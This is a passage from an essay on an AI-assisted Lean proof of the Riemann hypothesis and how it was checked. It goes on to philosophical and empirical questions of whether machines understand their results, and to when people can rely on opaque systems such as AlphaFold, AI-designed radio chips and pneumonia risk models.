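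The positions of these zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread. There are 37,607,912,018 primes up to a trillion, and the standard estimate is off by 38,263. The hypothesis guarantees an error of at most about 1.1 million there, and similarly small errors however far one counts. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, notes that mathematicians had proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". They could drop that condition as soon as they trusted the proof.

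The news came out on Friday 20 November 2026. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* recounts that Scott Armstrong, a mathematical physicist in Paris, checked that a four-page note on Alpöge's website came with a Lean proof, then posted a screenshot of the note. The proof was an archive of Lean code in 14 parts. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that volunteers counted 175,187 files, about 17 million lines with no comments, and around 819,000 theorems and lemmas. The code also proves the corresponding hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe the primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15.

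No paper was available. In his note, Alpöge wrote that the written proof was more than 250,000 pages long and that it would be inappropriate to post it. The following Monday he called that number a "joke". *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real length as 60,000 pages, four times as long as the original classification of finite simple groups. Alpöge also wrote that he expected most of the proof to turn out to be unnecessary.

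### What Alpöge did and what Claude did

Alpöge describes the argument as a descendant of Stepanov's method, which mathematicians had used to prove a version of the hypothesis for curves over finite number systems. The method bounds the number of points, N, on such a curve by constructing a function that is zero at all of them but has at most D zeros, counted with multiplicity. If the function has a zero of multiplicity m at every point, N is at most D/m, so a large m gives a strong bound.

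Multiplicity is hard to carry over to whole numbers because a repeated zero of a polynomial is also a zero of its derivative, and whole numbers have no obvious derivative. By Alpöge's account, he had combined two ideas in a simpler setting and steered the work towards a similar situation for the primes. Claude then suggested replacing multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn a highly symmetric function belonging to one group of matrices into one belonging to another group. For a sum over primes up to X, the chain would have about √X links. Alpöge said this suggestion was the line that would astonish other mathematicians.

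Alpöge also admitted how much of the argument was beyond him. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes his remark that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Alpöge wrote that he had little mastery of the higher-rank groups that the last stage depends on, and that parts of his timeline, which runs from 6 October to 16 November, paraphrased Claude's summary. He published the work as a complete result that he still had to learn.

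### Checking 17 million lines

Eight days earlier Buzzard had published his questions for anyone who wants to believe a Lean proof, beginning with whether the formal statement matches the theorem. Here that was unusually easy to settle, because Mathlib already contained a short definition of the Riemann hypothesis. It requires every complex number at which zeta is zero to have real part 1/2, leaving aside the number 1 and the negative even numbers. Without the exception for negative even numbers the statement would be false, since zeta is zero at −2.

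*The Twenty Lines*, from Artificial Wasteland, explains where the exception for 1 came from. Zeta has no value at 1, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, and Mathlib's construction happens to give about −0.977. David Loeffler's first formal statement of the hypothesis did not exclude 1, and Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. Without the exception, the formal statement would have been trivially false if this meaningless value had been 0, but it isn't 0, so the exception makes no difference.

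Loeffler and Michael Stoll described their work on zeta in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), long before the proof existed, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to suit it. The statements about Dirichlet L-functions needed more care because they came with the release. They cover only zeros whose real part is strictly between 0 and 1. If one of them had also allowed a real part of 0, it would have been false, because some of these functions have infinitely many zeros there. All the statements together take about twenty lines.

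Programs answered Buzzard's other questions. Andrew Sutherland of MIT was the first to compile the code independently, and had done so within hours of the announcement. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, lists his results as of that evening:

- All 175,187 modules, one for each file, compiled without errors.
- The main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms.
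- Lean's kernel accepted every module when a tool ran the stored proofs through it again.
- The independent checker nanoda accepted the whole exported proof in just under 28 minutes.
- Con-leche, the checker with a proof of its own consistency, accepted all 1,468,418 declarations (definitions and theorems) in 3 minutes and 15 seconds, using 64 processor threads.

The few failures were problems with the tools. An older version of con-leche gave no verdict because it did not support one kind of definition in the proof. Another checker, lean4lean, reached its step limit on five modules and accepted them once Sutherland raised it. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, records a separate check at the University of Waterloo, which started from Alpöge's archive and finished the next day with no errors.

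On 21 November the maintainers of Lean and its library announced that they had "full confidence" in the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies that the proof meets all four of Buzzard's criteria. By then dozens of people had compiled the code, and two separate tools had confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis.

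The announcement may have been slightly premature in listing Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the exported proof. Maier writes that on the morning of 22 November that kernel's run had still not produced a result. The same kernel had already accepted every module separately, so there was little reason to worry. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, released a proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein ran six kernels on it, including Lean's own, and after five hours all had accepted it.

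### The rival proof

Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a 940-page manuscript in which Alessandro Masullo, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, claimed to prove the generalised hypothesis without help from AI. Vakil wrote that the number theorist Brian Conrad had been studying the manuscript for months and that it was "so far looking good". Vakil had planned to wait until Masullo had polished it, but now thought it best to publish the draft. Quanta Magazine reports that many number theorists were cautious because an earlier attempt by Masullo had failed.

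The doubts were justified. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, records that Vakil added a warning about eight hours later. Several people had written to him about problems they had found with the help of AI models. About ninety people and their coding agents then set out to formalise the manuscript. By 30 November, McBurnett writes, they had found 293 statements that were false as printed. Such errors are sometimes easy to correct, but the project also showed that the whole argument rests on a step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis itself. Masullo would have to prove the hypothesis some other way to justify that step, so his manuscript does not prove it as it stands.

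Readers who can follow an argument can evidently still miss where it fails. A leading expert followed Masullo's manuscript for months without finding the flaw. Nobody could follow Alpöge's, yet within a day there was hardly any doubt that it was correct.

### What people knew two weeks later

Torres recounts that Tao compared three AI-assisted results from 20 November by how well people had digested them, and ranked the Riemann proof as the least digested because it existed only in Lean. On a first look, he could tell that it drew on much of the Langlands program, a large web of connections between number theory and symmetry. Recognising the fields a proof draws on is much less than understanding how its argument fits together.

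By 22 November Rubinstein already had a 265-page guide to the case of the zeta function, written by Claude and two other AI systems under his direction. It deduces the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound for a weighted sum over powers of primes, and two estimates that it derives from published theorems. But it only reduces the main inequality to thirteen further hypotheses and proves none of them outright, so readers still have to rely on the Lean code for those. The guide therefore outlines the argument but leaves out most of why it works.

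McBurnett quotes Buzzard as saying that week, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". In July Buzzard had told Roytburg that a person understands a result once its main idea can "fit in your brain" and she can work out the rest again from there. By that standard, no person understood the proof when the Lean community certified it on 21 November. Sutherland and the other checkers understood the statement and the tests, and didn't need to know anything about theta lifts.

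People did understand parts of the proof, though. Hamami and Morris picture a proof's plan as a tree, and Alpöge knew the top of this one. He could say that the argument imitates Stepanov's method and what takes the place of multiplicity. Near the bottom are many published theorems, most of which specialists presumably understand. No person seems to have understood the middle, which explains why a chain of that length gives a strong enough bound and how the published theorems combine to produce it. Experts on the finite simple groups could ask one another about the parts they didn't know, but anyone with questions about the middle of this proof could ask only Claude.

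People could use the result without waiting for an explanation. Maier reports that someone combined the proof with an earlier piece of Lean code to obtain Robin's inequality, which limits how large the sum of a number's divisors can be for every number above 5,040. This required only the theorem's statement. Within ten days, Axiom extended the method to similar hypotheses for whole families of number systems, on the assumption that three published theorems are correct. This extension is weaker evidence of understanding than it would usually be, because AI did much of the work, according to McBurnett, at a time when no mathematician could yet explain the original proof from beginning to end.

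## Whether the machine that finds a solution understands it

If Claude understood its proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the proof was not a solution without understanding, even though no person could explain all of it. Whether such solutions exist therefore depends partly on whether a machine can understand what it finds.

A machine can find an insight without understanding it. Herbert Gelernter wrote an early program that proved theorems in geometry, including the theorem that a triangle ABC with AB = AC has equal angles at B and C. The program compared the triangle with its mirror image, ACB. AB equals AC, AC equals AB, and both triangles have the side BC, so they are congruent and the two angles are equal. Delarivière and Van Kerkhove (2017), in *The "Artificial Mathematician" Objection*, call this move ingenious, but add that the program did not appreciate it and that appreciation played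 no part in finding the proof. Whether a system understands its proof is harder to judge when the system can also discuss it.

### Searle's Chinese room

In the 1970s Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about stories. In one story a man orders a hamburger, gets one burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. A program could answer that he hadn't eaten it, though this isn't stated in the story. Some researchers claimed that such programs literally understood the stories.

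In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) tests the claim that a computer programmed to answer questions about a story understands the story. He imagines doing the computer's job himself, in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of English rules for matching the symbols by their shapes. People outside pass in a story and some questions, and he follows the rules and passes back answers as good as a native speaker's. But he knows no Chinese and understands nothing of the story. A computer running the program has nothing that he lacks, so Searle concludes that it understands nothing either.

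According to the "systems reply", the man in Searle's Chinese room is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and symbols and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. Some defenders of the reply say he would now contain two subsystems, one for each language. Searle objects that the English subsystem knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which symbols follow which.

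This doesn't defeat the systems reply. Searle infers from the man's failure to understand Chinese that nothing in him understands it, but a part can have a property that the whole lacks. His stronger objection is that the only evidence for a subsystem that understands is its good answers, and the dispute is about whether good answers are enough to show understanding.

Connecting words to objects, such as hamburgers, also matters less in mathematics. Nobody can point to a finite simple group, so a mathematician's grasp of the term must come largely from how she uses it, and people can test a program on that too. Searle would reply that the man in the room also uses his symbols correctly. He thinks brains are machines, so he accepts that a machine could understand, but he denies that running a program could ever be enough. In his view a computer has no understanding at all, not even the partial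 kind he has of German. If he is right, AI systems understand none of their results. But his argument applies equally to all programs, so it can't be used to distinguish one that recites stored answers from one that can rework a proof.

### Block's lookup table

The philosopher Ned Block thinks that whether a program is intelligent depends partly on how it works. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), he considered the view that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. He imagined a machine that stores every possible hour-long conversation in which one party's replies are all sensible. Programmers have written these replies in advance, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would type. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. After each new remark, it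 does the same with the stored conversations that match the whole exchange so far.

The machine would pass any hour-long test, but Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because all the intelligence in its replies is the programmers'. His argument is about intelligence, but it also applies to understanding. Its table could hold a clear explanation of any proof, and the machine would print it without having reasoned about the proof.

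One objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block guesses that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour's conversation has about a hundred sentences. That makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that he is attacking a definition, so the machine only has to be logically possible. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to him, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence.

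The size of the table matters more for judging a real system. No real computer can store an answer to every question, so a system that reliably answers new and varied ones must have a more compact way of producing answers. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon thought the task of intelligence was to avoid an exponential explosion of search. Block points out that anyone who adds this condition to the definition of intelligence has conceded that inner workings matter. He is right, but passing tests can still be good evidence of understanding, even if understanding is something more than passing them.

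### Competence without comprehension

Daniel Dennett thinks comprehension is an effect of many competences and not an independent source of them, though people assume the reverse. In *A Perfect and Beautiful Machine*, he recalls that "computers" were once people, who had to understand mathematics to do their jobs. Turing realised that the job could be split into mechanical steps that require no understanding, so a machine could do arithmetic without knowing what arithmetic is. Dennett calls this competence without comprehension. In a talk for Big Think, he said that people send their children to university for comprehension because they think competence comes from it.

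Understanding can therefore build up by degrees rather than appear all at once. Searle also accepts degrees of understanding, since he understands French less well than English and German less well than French, but he thinks an adding machine has none. Dennett is cautious too, and advises against attributing comprehension to anything whose competence people can explain without it.

Delarivière and Van Kerkhove defend a similar view of mathematics. They define understanding a mathematical object as having the abilities that mathematicians consider appropriate and valuable for it. In one of their dialogues, a mathematician objects that this confuses understanding with its symptoms, because people have mental representations that produce their abilities. A philosopher asks her to imagine interviewing a job candidate who supposedly has a perfect mental picture of a proof but no mathematical ability,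 and she admits that she would be sceptical. He finds it just as odd to say that a candidate with every relevant ability understands nothing.

Block's machine shows that saying this isn't always odd, since anyone who looked inside would have good reason to say it. Without such a reason, though, the philosopher's presumption is fair. Block also allows that a machine's intelligence can be its own if it learns and solves problems for itself. In another of the dialogues, an artificial mathematician proves a theorem that its programmer had tried and failed to prove. The machine argues that if the knowledge were really the programmer's, Giuseppe Peano would deserve the credit for everything anyone derives from his axioms.

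The mathematician also objects that mathematical thinking is informal, while computers follow rigid rules. Delarivière and Van Kerkhove reply that a program could follow strict rules at a low level and still reason informally. They compare this to clouds, which may have no exact laws of their own. There are laws about the molecules in clouds, and a program that simulated the molecules would also simulate the clouds. They expected artificial mathematicians to come from systems that resemble the brain at some level of abstraction. Neural networks fit that description better than the rule-based provers of 2017 did.

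### Four tests of understanding

If abilities are evidence of understanding, the tests should be hard to pass by memory or brute force alone. Take the theorem that n² + 3n is always even because one of its factors, n and n + 3, is even. Someone who understands the proof should be able to do four things:

1. Explain it at several levels, from the idea about the factors down to the algebra.
2. Predict what happens if 4 replaces 3. (The theorem fails for odd n.)
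3. Carry the idea to a new problem, such as why n³ − n is always a multiple of 3. (It equals (n − 1)n(n + 1), and one of any three consecutive numbers is a multiple of 3.)
4. Repair a damaged proof, such as one that claims n and n + 3 are both even. (Exactly one of them is.)

An ordinary lookup table, such as a list of the values of n² + 3n for the first million numbers, fails all four tests, but Block's table passes them if its programmers thought of the questions in advance.

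An exhaustive solver does surprisingly well. It only has to check even and odd n, and if 4 replaces 3, it checks both again and finds that odd n fails. For n³ − n it checks the three possible remainders on division by 3. It can replace a damaged proof with a sound one, though its only explanation is a list of cases. It fails when a question covers infinitely many problems. For example, the product of any k consecutive whole numbers is a multiple of k, because one of the numbers is. A person who has grasped this idea can see that the result holds for every k, but the solver has to start again for each k and never finishes.

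*On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022) proposes a similar standard for science. Following the ideas of the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks, it holds that a machine understands a theory if it can recognise the theory's characteristic consequences without exact calculation and use them in a new context. A second sufficient condition is that the machine can pass its understanding on to a human expert. But a good textbook can do that too, so the expert should at least be able to ask the machine questions that nobody prepared it for. De Regt also co-wrote a 2024 proposal, led by Barman, for a benchmark of scientific understanding in humans and machines.

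Thompson's evolved circuit can't answer questions, but it is the solution, and the evolutionary algorithm is what found it. After Thompson moved the circuit to another part of the chip, the algorithm repaired it, but only by varying and scoring circuits as before, without identifying what had gone wrong.

A language model could pass all four tests on n² + 3n by recalling similar textbook problems. Its own proofs would test it better, and some projects in 2026 informally tested models this way. Axiom's agents repaired a broken argument in the classification of finite simple groups, although two human experts supplied the approach. AI also did much of the work when Axiom extended the method of the Riemann proof to other number systems. The evidence that AI can explain proofs is weaker. Claude and two other AI systems wrote a guide to the Riemann proof, but the guide leaves out most of why the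 proof works.

People directed all this work, so it is hard to tell how much of the success is due to the models. Also, a model that explains its proof in a new session may be working it out from the text, as any reader would. In that case, a good explanation would show that the model can understand the proof now, but not that it understood the proof when it found it.

### Defining a concept and using it

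Tests written for people can be misleading when a program takes them. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (2022) describes how BERT, an early language model, came close to human performance on a test about everyday arguments by relying on accidental correlations in the data. People taking the test would not normally notice these correlations.

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why an exam can be a valid test of understanding for people but not for models. People misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. A person who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get both the definition and her own haikus wrong. A correct definition is therefore good evidence that a person can use the concept, but it may not be good evidence for a model whose mistakes follow other patterns.

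"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" (2025) tested Llama 3.3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After giving a correct definition, they still failed 40% of the tasks that asked them to write an example of the concept, and 40% of those that asked them to edit one. They also misjudged whether an example fitted the concept about 28% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that the word didn't rhyme.

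In another experiment, Mancoridis and colleagues had models write an example or a non-example of a concept and later judge which it was. GPT-4o's two answers conflicted about 32% of the time, but DeepSeek-R1's did only about 2% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 had still got about half of the editing tasks wrong. Those mistakes may have come less from conflicting ideas of a concept than from a consistent misunderstanding of how to apply it.

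The study shows that a correct definition was weak evidence of understanding in these models. It does not show how people would have done, because Mancoridis and colleagues rely on examples to argue that a person who understood the concepts would not make such mistakes. Unusual mistakes are also not necessarily a sign of poor understanding. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) notes that reproducing human errors may be counterproductive in theorem proving. All seven models are also much less capable than those of late 2026.

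### Getting easy questions right every time

A newer study, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026), tests whether models can answer variants of the same easy question. It covers 18 models and 544 questions in 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that change names, order or layout but require the same skill. The tasks include counting objects in a picture, following arrows and reordering letters. Each model answered every question six times without tools.

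OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also used the six answers to estimate how often a model would get all four questions in a family right on four tries each, or 16 correct answers in a row. The estimates were 92.4% of families for Astra, 73.7% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and 18.6% for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of the smallest models.

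Small error rates add up over 16 tries, so some of this drop is inevitable. If Astra's mistakes were spread at random, it would get all 16 right only about 70% of the time. Its actual score is much higher because its mistakes are concentrated on a few questions. In most of the families where one of the top 12 models made a mistake, it missed only one of the four questions. A model that lacked the underlying skill would probably miss several. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, which suggests that it was harder than it looked or exposed a weakness that the models share.

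Most of the mistakes are also weak evidence about reasoning, since about 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image. In the errors most relevant to understanding, a model solved the familiar version of a puzzle and ignored a changed detail, or accepted a false premise. These made up about 8% of the wrong answers, or roughly 440 errors in nearly 59,000 attempts, even though Kelly and colleagues had chosen questions that earlier models got wrong.

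People are not perfectly consistent either. Kelly and colleagues gave people only the original questions, once each, and participants correctly answered 90.8% of those used in the final exam. Someone with that accuracy who made mistakes at random would get 16 in a row right only about a fifth of the time. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) retested people on everyday reasoning questions they had got wrong, and found only moderate consistency between their first and second answers. An occasional wrong answer is therefore poor evidence that a model or a person doesn't understand.

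### Understanding or a store of partial skills

A model could pass many tests by using many separate skills, each limited to a narrow range of questions. *Do Zombies Understand?* (2024) concludes that a chatbot able to pass every test anyone could set would understand in a functional sense. The paper also notes that chess served as a test of machine understanding for nearly fifty years, until programs mastered it and researchers moved on to harder tests. Moving on is reasonable when a program's success shows that search alone can pass the test, though critics call it moving the goalposts.

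Consistency among a system's answers would be better evidence of understanding. Someone who understands why n² + 3n is even uses the same idea about its two factors in all four tests. If she wrongly believed that n and n + 3 were both even, her explanation, prediction and repair would all be wrong, and correcting that belief would fix all three. A system that used a separate skill for each test could give a perfect explanation and then make a repair that contradicts it, as GPT-4o did with its rhyme. An examiner could therefore change one assumption in a proof and check whether all the system's answers change to match.

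The questions should also be new, and there should be too many possible questions for anyone to store all the answers. Kelly and colleagues keep 432 of their 544 questions private for a similar reason. Even so, a system with enough separate skills might keep passing such a test for a long time, and Block would still want to look inside it.

Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a good case for such a test. No person seems to know why its long chain of theta lifts gives a strong enough bound. Mathematicians could ask Claude to explain this and to predict what bound a chain half as long would give. They could then ask for a Lean proof of the prediction and check whether the step that fails in the shorter chain is the one Claude had called essential.

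## Relying on designs and predictions no one can explain

A proof assistant can check a proof that nobody understands, but most solutions outside mathematics come with no proof that they work. People have to test a new radio chip or a forecast of which patients will survive, and they can test it on only some of the cases where they will later rely on it. If nobody can explain how the solution works, almost all the reason to trust it comes from those tests.

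### Opacity and borrowed reasons

The philosopher Paul Humphreys gave the usual definition of opacity while writing about computer simulations. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she doesn't know every element of it that bears on whether to believe its result. It is essentially opaque to her if a being like her could never know them all. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) separates two ways this can happen. The steps may go by too fast to record, or she may have a complete record and no realistic hope of checking it. Someone who knows her computer's circuits could justify every step of a program that prints "hello world", but nobody could do that for a large simulation.

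Scientists have long worked with processes that are opaque in this sense. Physicists used Monte Carlo simulations, which estimate quantities from random samples, even when these were inscrutable in practice, as a post on Crooked Timber (2026) points out. Neural networks add a further difficulty, because a person with time to follow every multiplication, each of them easy, might still not learn what they have to do with pneumonia. *Explaining Epistemic Opacity* (Alvarado, 2021) argues that some of the opacity in simulations and machine learning doesn't come from people's limitations, so more skill would not remove it.

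People also rely constantly on reasoning they haven't followed. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, admits that he believes smoking causes lung cancer without having the evidence himself. He has good reason to believe that experts have good reasons, but this adds nothing to the evidence about smoking. He still thinks it is rational to defer to them, because someone who insisted on judging everything for herself would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs.

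Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors, whose teams examined more than two million pictures to find 47 events of the kind they wanted. Many of the authors would not have known how a given number in the paper was obtained. Hardwig concludes that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or the knowledge belongs to the group.

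Hardwig's one condition is that the chain of deference has to end with somebody who has the evidence. It did in the physics experiment, because each number had been worked out by somebody. When a doctor relies on a neural network, the chain ends with the people who tested it. They have evidence that the network is usually right, but nobody has the reasons why this particular patient is at low risk. The doctor therefore trusts the testers much as Hardwig trusts cancer researchers, and uses the network as she would use a thermometer.

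The difference matters when something seems wrong. A layman who objects may not be able to judge the expert's answer, but other experts can. If the network is opaque, people can judge its results but not its reasoning. Experts and networks also differ in whose motives matter. An entry on testimony in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes trusting a speaker's word as granting authority to someone who is capable of lying. Hardwig allows a layman to refuse to defer if he suspects that an expert is biased or is covering for colleagues. A pneumonia model cannot cover for colleagues, but the company that sells it may have a strong incentive to describe the tests favorably.

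### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a system fails in a fraction p of cases, and testers try it on n cases drawn independently from those it will meet. The chance that they see no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1% and n is 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. If all 300 tests succeed, the testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 1%, because a system with a higher rate would pass all 300 less than 5% of the time. For n tests without a failure, the limit is about 3/n, since e⁻³ is about 0.05. To get the limit down to one failure in a million, they would need about three million tests without a failure.

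Even then, the limit applies only to the average. If one patient in a thousand belongs to a group for which the system always fails, 300 tests will include nobody from that group about 74% of the time.

The tests must also be new to the system. Among a thousand candidate designs that each fail 1% of the time, about 49 would pass 300 tests in a row by luck, and a search that keeps whatever passes would keep them. The designs it selects need fresh tests, preferably of a different kind, because a search can also find designs that pass only because of weaknesses in the original test.

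The most serious limitation is that the bound holds only for cases like those tested. Engineers usually rely on theory to predict what will happen in other cases. They don't have to drive every possible lorry over a bridge, because they know how stress depends on weight. With an opaque system, they may not know which differences between a tested case and a new one matter.

### Protein structures with confidence scores

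A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and finding that shape by experiment can take months or years. AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind presented in 2020, predicts the shape from the order of the amino acids. Its neural network compares the chain with related ones from other species, because positions that tend to change together often touch in the folded protein. It also uses patterns learned from structures that experimenters have already determined.

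In 2020 AlphaFold 2 entered CASP, a blind test on proteins whose structures were not yet public. Its typical error in placing the protein's backbone was about 1 ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method. This is better evidence than most opaque systems have, because the answers could not have been in the training data or known to the designers.

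AlphaFold also estimates its own accuracy. It gives each amino acid a score from 0 to 100 for how closely the predicted structure around it should match the structure found by experiment. Biologists treat predictions that score above 90 as very reliable and those below 50 as largely meaningless, often because that part of the protein has no fixed shape. A separate score estimates the error in the relative position of two parts of the protein, since AlphaFold can predict the shape of each part correctly but arrange them wrongly.

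AlphaFold's confidence scores help a great deal, but they are predictions by the same network that predicts the structures. When Thomas Terwilliger and his colleagues compared AlphaFold's predictions with maps from X-ray crystallography, many matched closely, but some parts with very high scores did not. They recommended treating the predictions as exceptionally useful hypotheses.

AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins bind to other molecules. Its developers reported that it sometimes predicts an orderly shape for a region that has none, though usually with a low confidence score. They also reported that it predicted a closed shape for a group of enzymes whether or not they held another molecule, although these enzymes are open when empty.

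In 2025 Matthew Masters, Amr Mahmoud and Markus Lill tested AlphaFold 3 and three similar systems on a protein that binds the small molecule ATP. They replaced all the amino acids in the binding site with glycine, the smallest amino acid. This removes most of the contacts that hold ATP in place, but all four systems still put it in the same spot. The systems seem to rely more on where ATP usually binds in this family of proteins than on the contacts that hold it there. A biologist studying a natural protein may never notice this, but it could badly mislead one who is designing a mutation to stop a molecule from binding.

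### Radio chips that look like QR codes

Chips that send and receive radio signals contain passive structures, pieces of metal whose shape determines how they affect a signal. Engineers usually build these from familiar parts, such as coils and transmission lines. Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton University instead divides the available area into a grid of tiles and uses a program to select which ones to fill with metal. An 18 × 18 grid allows about 10⁹⁷ layouts. In work published in 2024, Emir Ali Karahan, Sengupta and their colleagues trained a neural network to predict how a layout would behave and used an evolutionary algorithm to search for good ones. They had several of the designs made, and these worked.

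Sengupta wrote that one amplifier looked "more like an arbitrary pattern or perhaps a QR code" than the symmetrical structures engineers are used to. According to Boing Boing's *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones*, the prototypes beat the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and efficiency.

Engineers still have good reason to rely on these chips. As with NASA's evolved antenna, the physics is well understood even if the shape is not, so they can simulate the electromagnetic field of a finished layout without trusting the neural network that helped to find it. They can then measure the chip itself across its operating frequencies. In *Deep-Learning-Based Pixelated Microwave Filter Design*, Zhou, Bannister and colleagues (2026) did this for a filter designed in a similar way. The filter passed signals up to 7 GHz and cut those beyond 9.5 GHz to less than a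 hundredth of their power, closely matching the simulation. Their maps of its electric field showed patterns like those of standard parts, either coupled transmission lines or stubs, so the layout may be more familiar than it looks.

The lack of an explanation matters most when a design fails, because engineers don't know what to change. In *Can Language Models See the Circuit in Pixelated RFIC Passives?*, Zhou and Sengupta (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 seven failed layouts. The model could change at most twelve tiles in each and ask for five simulations. It improved all seven and brought five up to specification. In one layout, it identified a block of metal as a capacitor plate connected only to ground, and changed two tiles to connect the block to the signal path instead. It predicted that the loss would fall from 0.80 to 0.42 decibels, and the simulation gave 0.46.

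A correct prediction of what a repair will do is better evidence of understanding than the repair alone. But the model did much worse in a separate test, identifying the intended frequency of only three of eight successful layouts. Zhou and Sengupta also did not compare its repairs with random changes tested on the same budget, so some of the seven may have been easy to improve.

### The asthma rule

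In the mid-1990s, researchers in the United States wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models they tried. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues explain why the researchers decided against using the networks on patients.

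The researchers had also tried a program that learned readable rules, and one of its rules was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The records did show this pattern, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Sending them home because a model rated them low-risk would have deprived them of that treatment.

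The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, though nobody showed that they had. They knew several ways to correct the pattern, such as retraining the networks without asthma patients. But they worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. If pregnant women also received more intensive care, for instance, a network might have learned to send them home too. The researchers chose logistic regression, a simpler model that adds up a weight for each feature of the patient. It had also learned to treat asthma as lowering risk, but they could see the weight for asthma and change it.

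Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a newer kind of readable model, which they trained on 9,847 patients and tested on another 4,352. The model adds up risk scores for single features and pairs of features, and people can read each score from a graph. Given one patient who died and one who survived, 85.8% of the time it assigned the higher risk to the one who died, compared with 84.3% for logistic regression and 84.6% for random forests, a less readable method. So on these data, a readable model was at least as accurate as a less readable one.

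The asthma pattern appeared again, along with two that the first study had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk, perhaps because these patients too received earlier or more intensive care. A doctor can set such a graph to zero or redraw it. This may not remove the whole effect, because the model relies on correlations and a related feature, such as wheezing, could still produce part of it.

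More tests on the same hospitals' records would not have exposed the problem. The asthma patients in the test set had also received intensive care, so the tests would have confirmed that asthma patients rarely died. The records showed who died under the usual treatment, but the doctors needed to know who would die if sent home. In slides from a talk, Caruana (2022) notes that the unrepaired model is a good one for health insurers, who do want to know who will die under the usual treatment.

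### Is reliability enough?

Durán and Formanek argue that people can be justified in believing the results of a process they can't inspect, provided the process is reliable. They call this view computational reliabilism. People can judge reliability by checking the program and comparing its results with the world, testing whether the results hold when the assumptions change, looking at the past successes and failures of similar methods, and drawing on expert knowledge. *Beyond transparency* (2025), a later defence of the view, defines a reliable algorithm as one that gives true outputs most of the time.

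 The Princeton chips meet this standard easily, and so does AlphaFold for natural proteins like those in its blind tests.

The pneumonia networks are a harder case, because they were accurate on test patients and could still have killed people. A reliabilist can reply that nobody had shown the networks to be reliable at deciding who could safely go home, and that the doctors' expert knowledge gave reason to doubt them. I think this reply successfully defends the definition, but it leaves a practical problem. The doctors could apply their knowledge only because a different program had produced the asthma rule in a form they could read.

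Kathleen Creel distinguishes three things people might need to know about a program: the rules by which the whole program works, how its code carries them out, and what happened when it ran on a particular machine with particular data. The readable pneumonia model provides the first kind of transparency. The third matters too, because 91% of the patients had a recorded heart rate of zero, which meant only that nobody had measured it or that it was assumed to be normal. AlphaFold 2's code is public, but reading it does not reveal what the trained network has learned about proteins. An engineer could know everything about the program that produced a chip layout and still not know why that arrangement of metal works.

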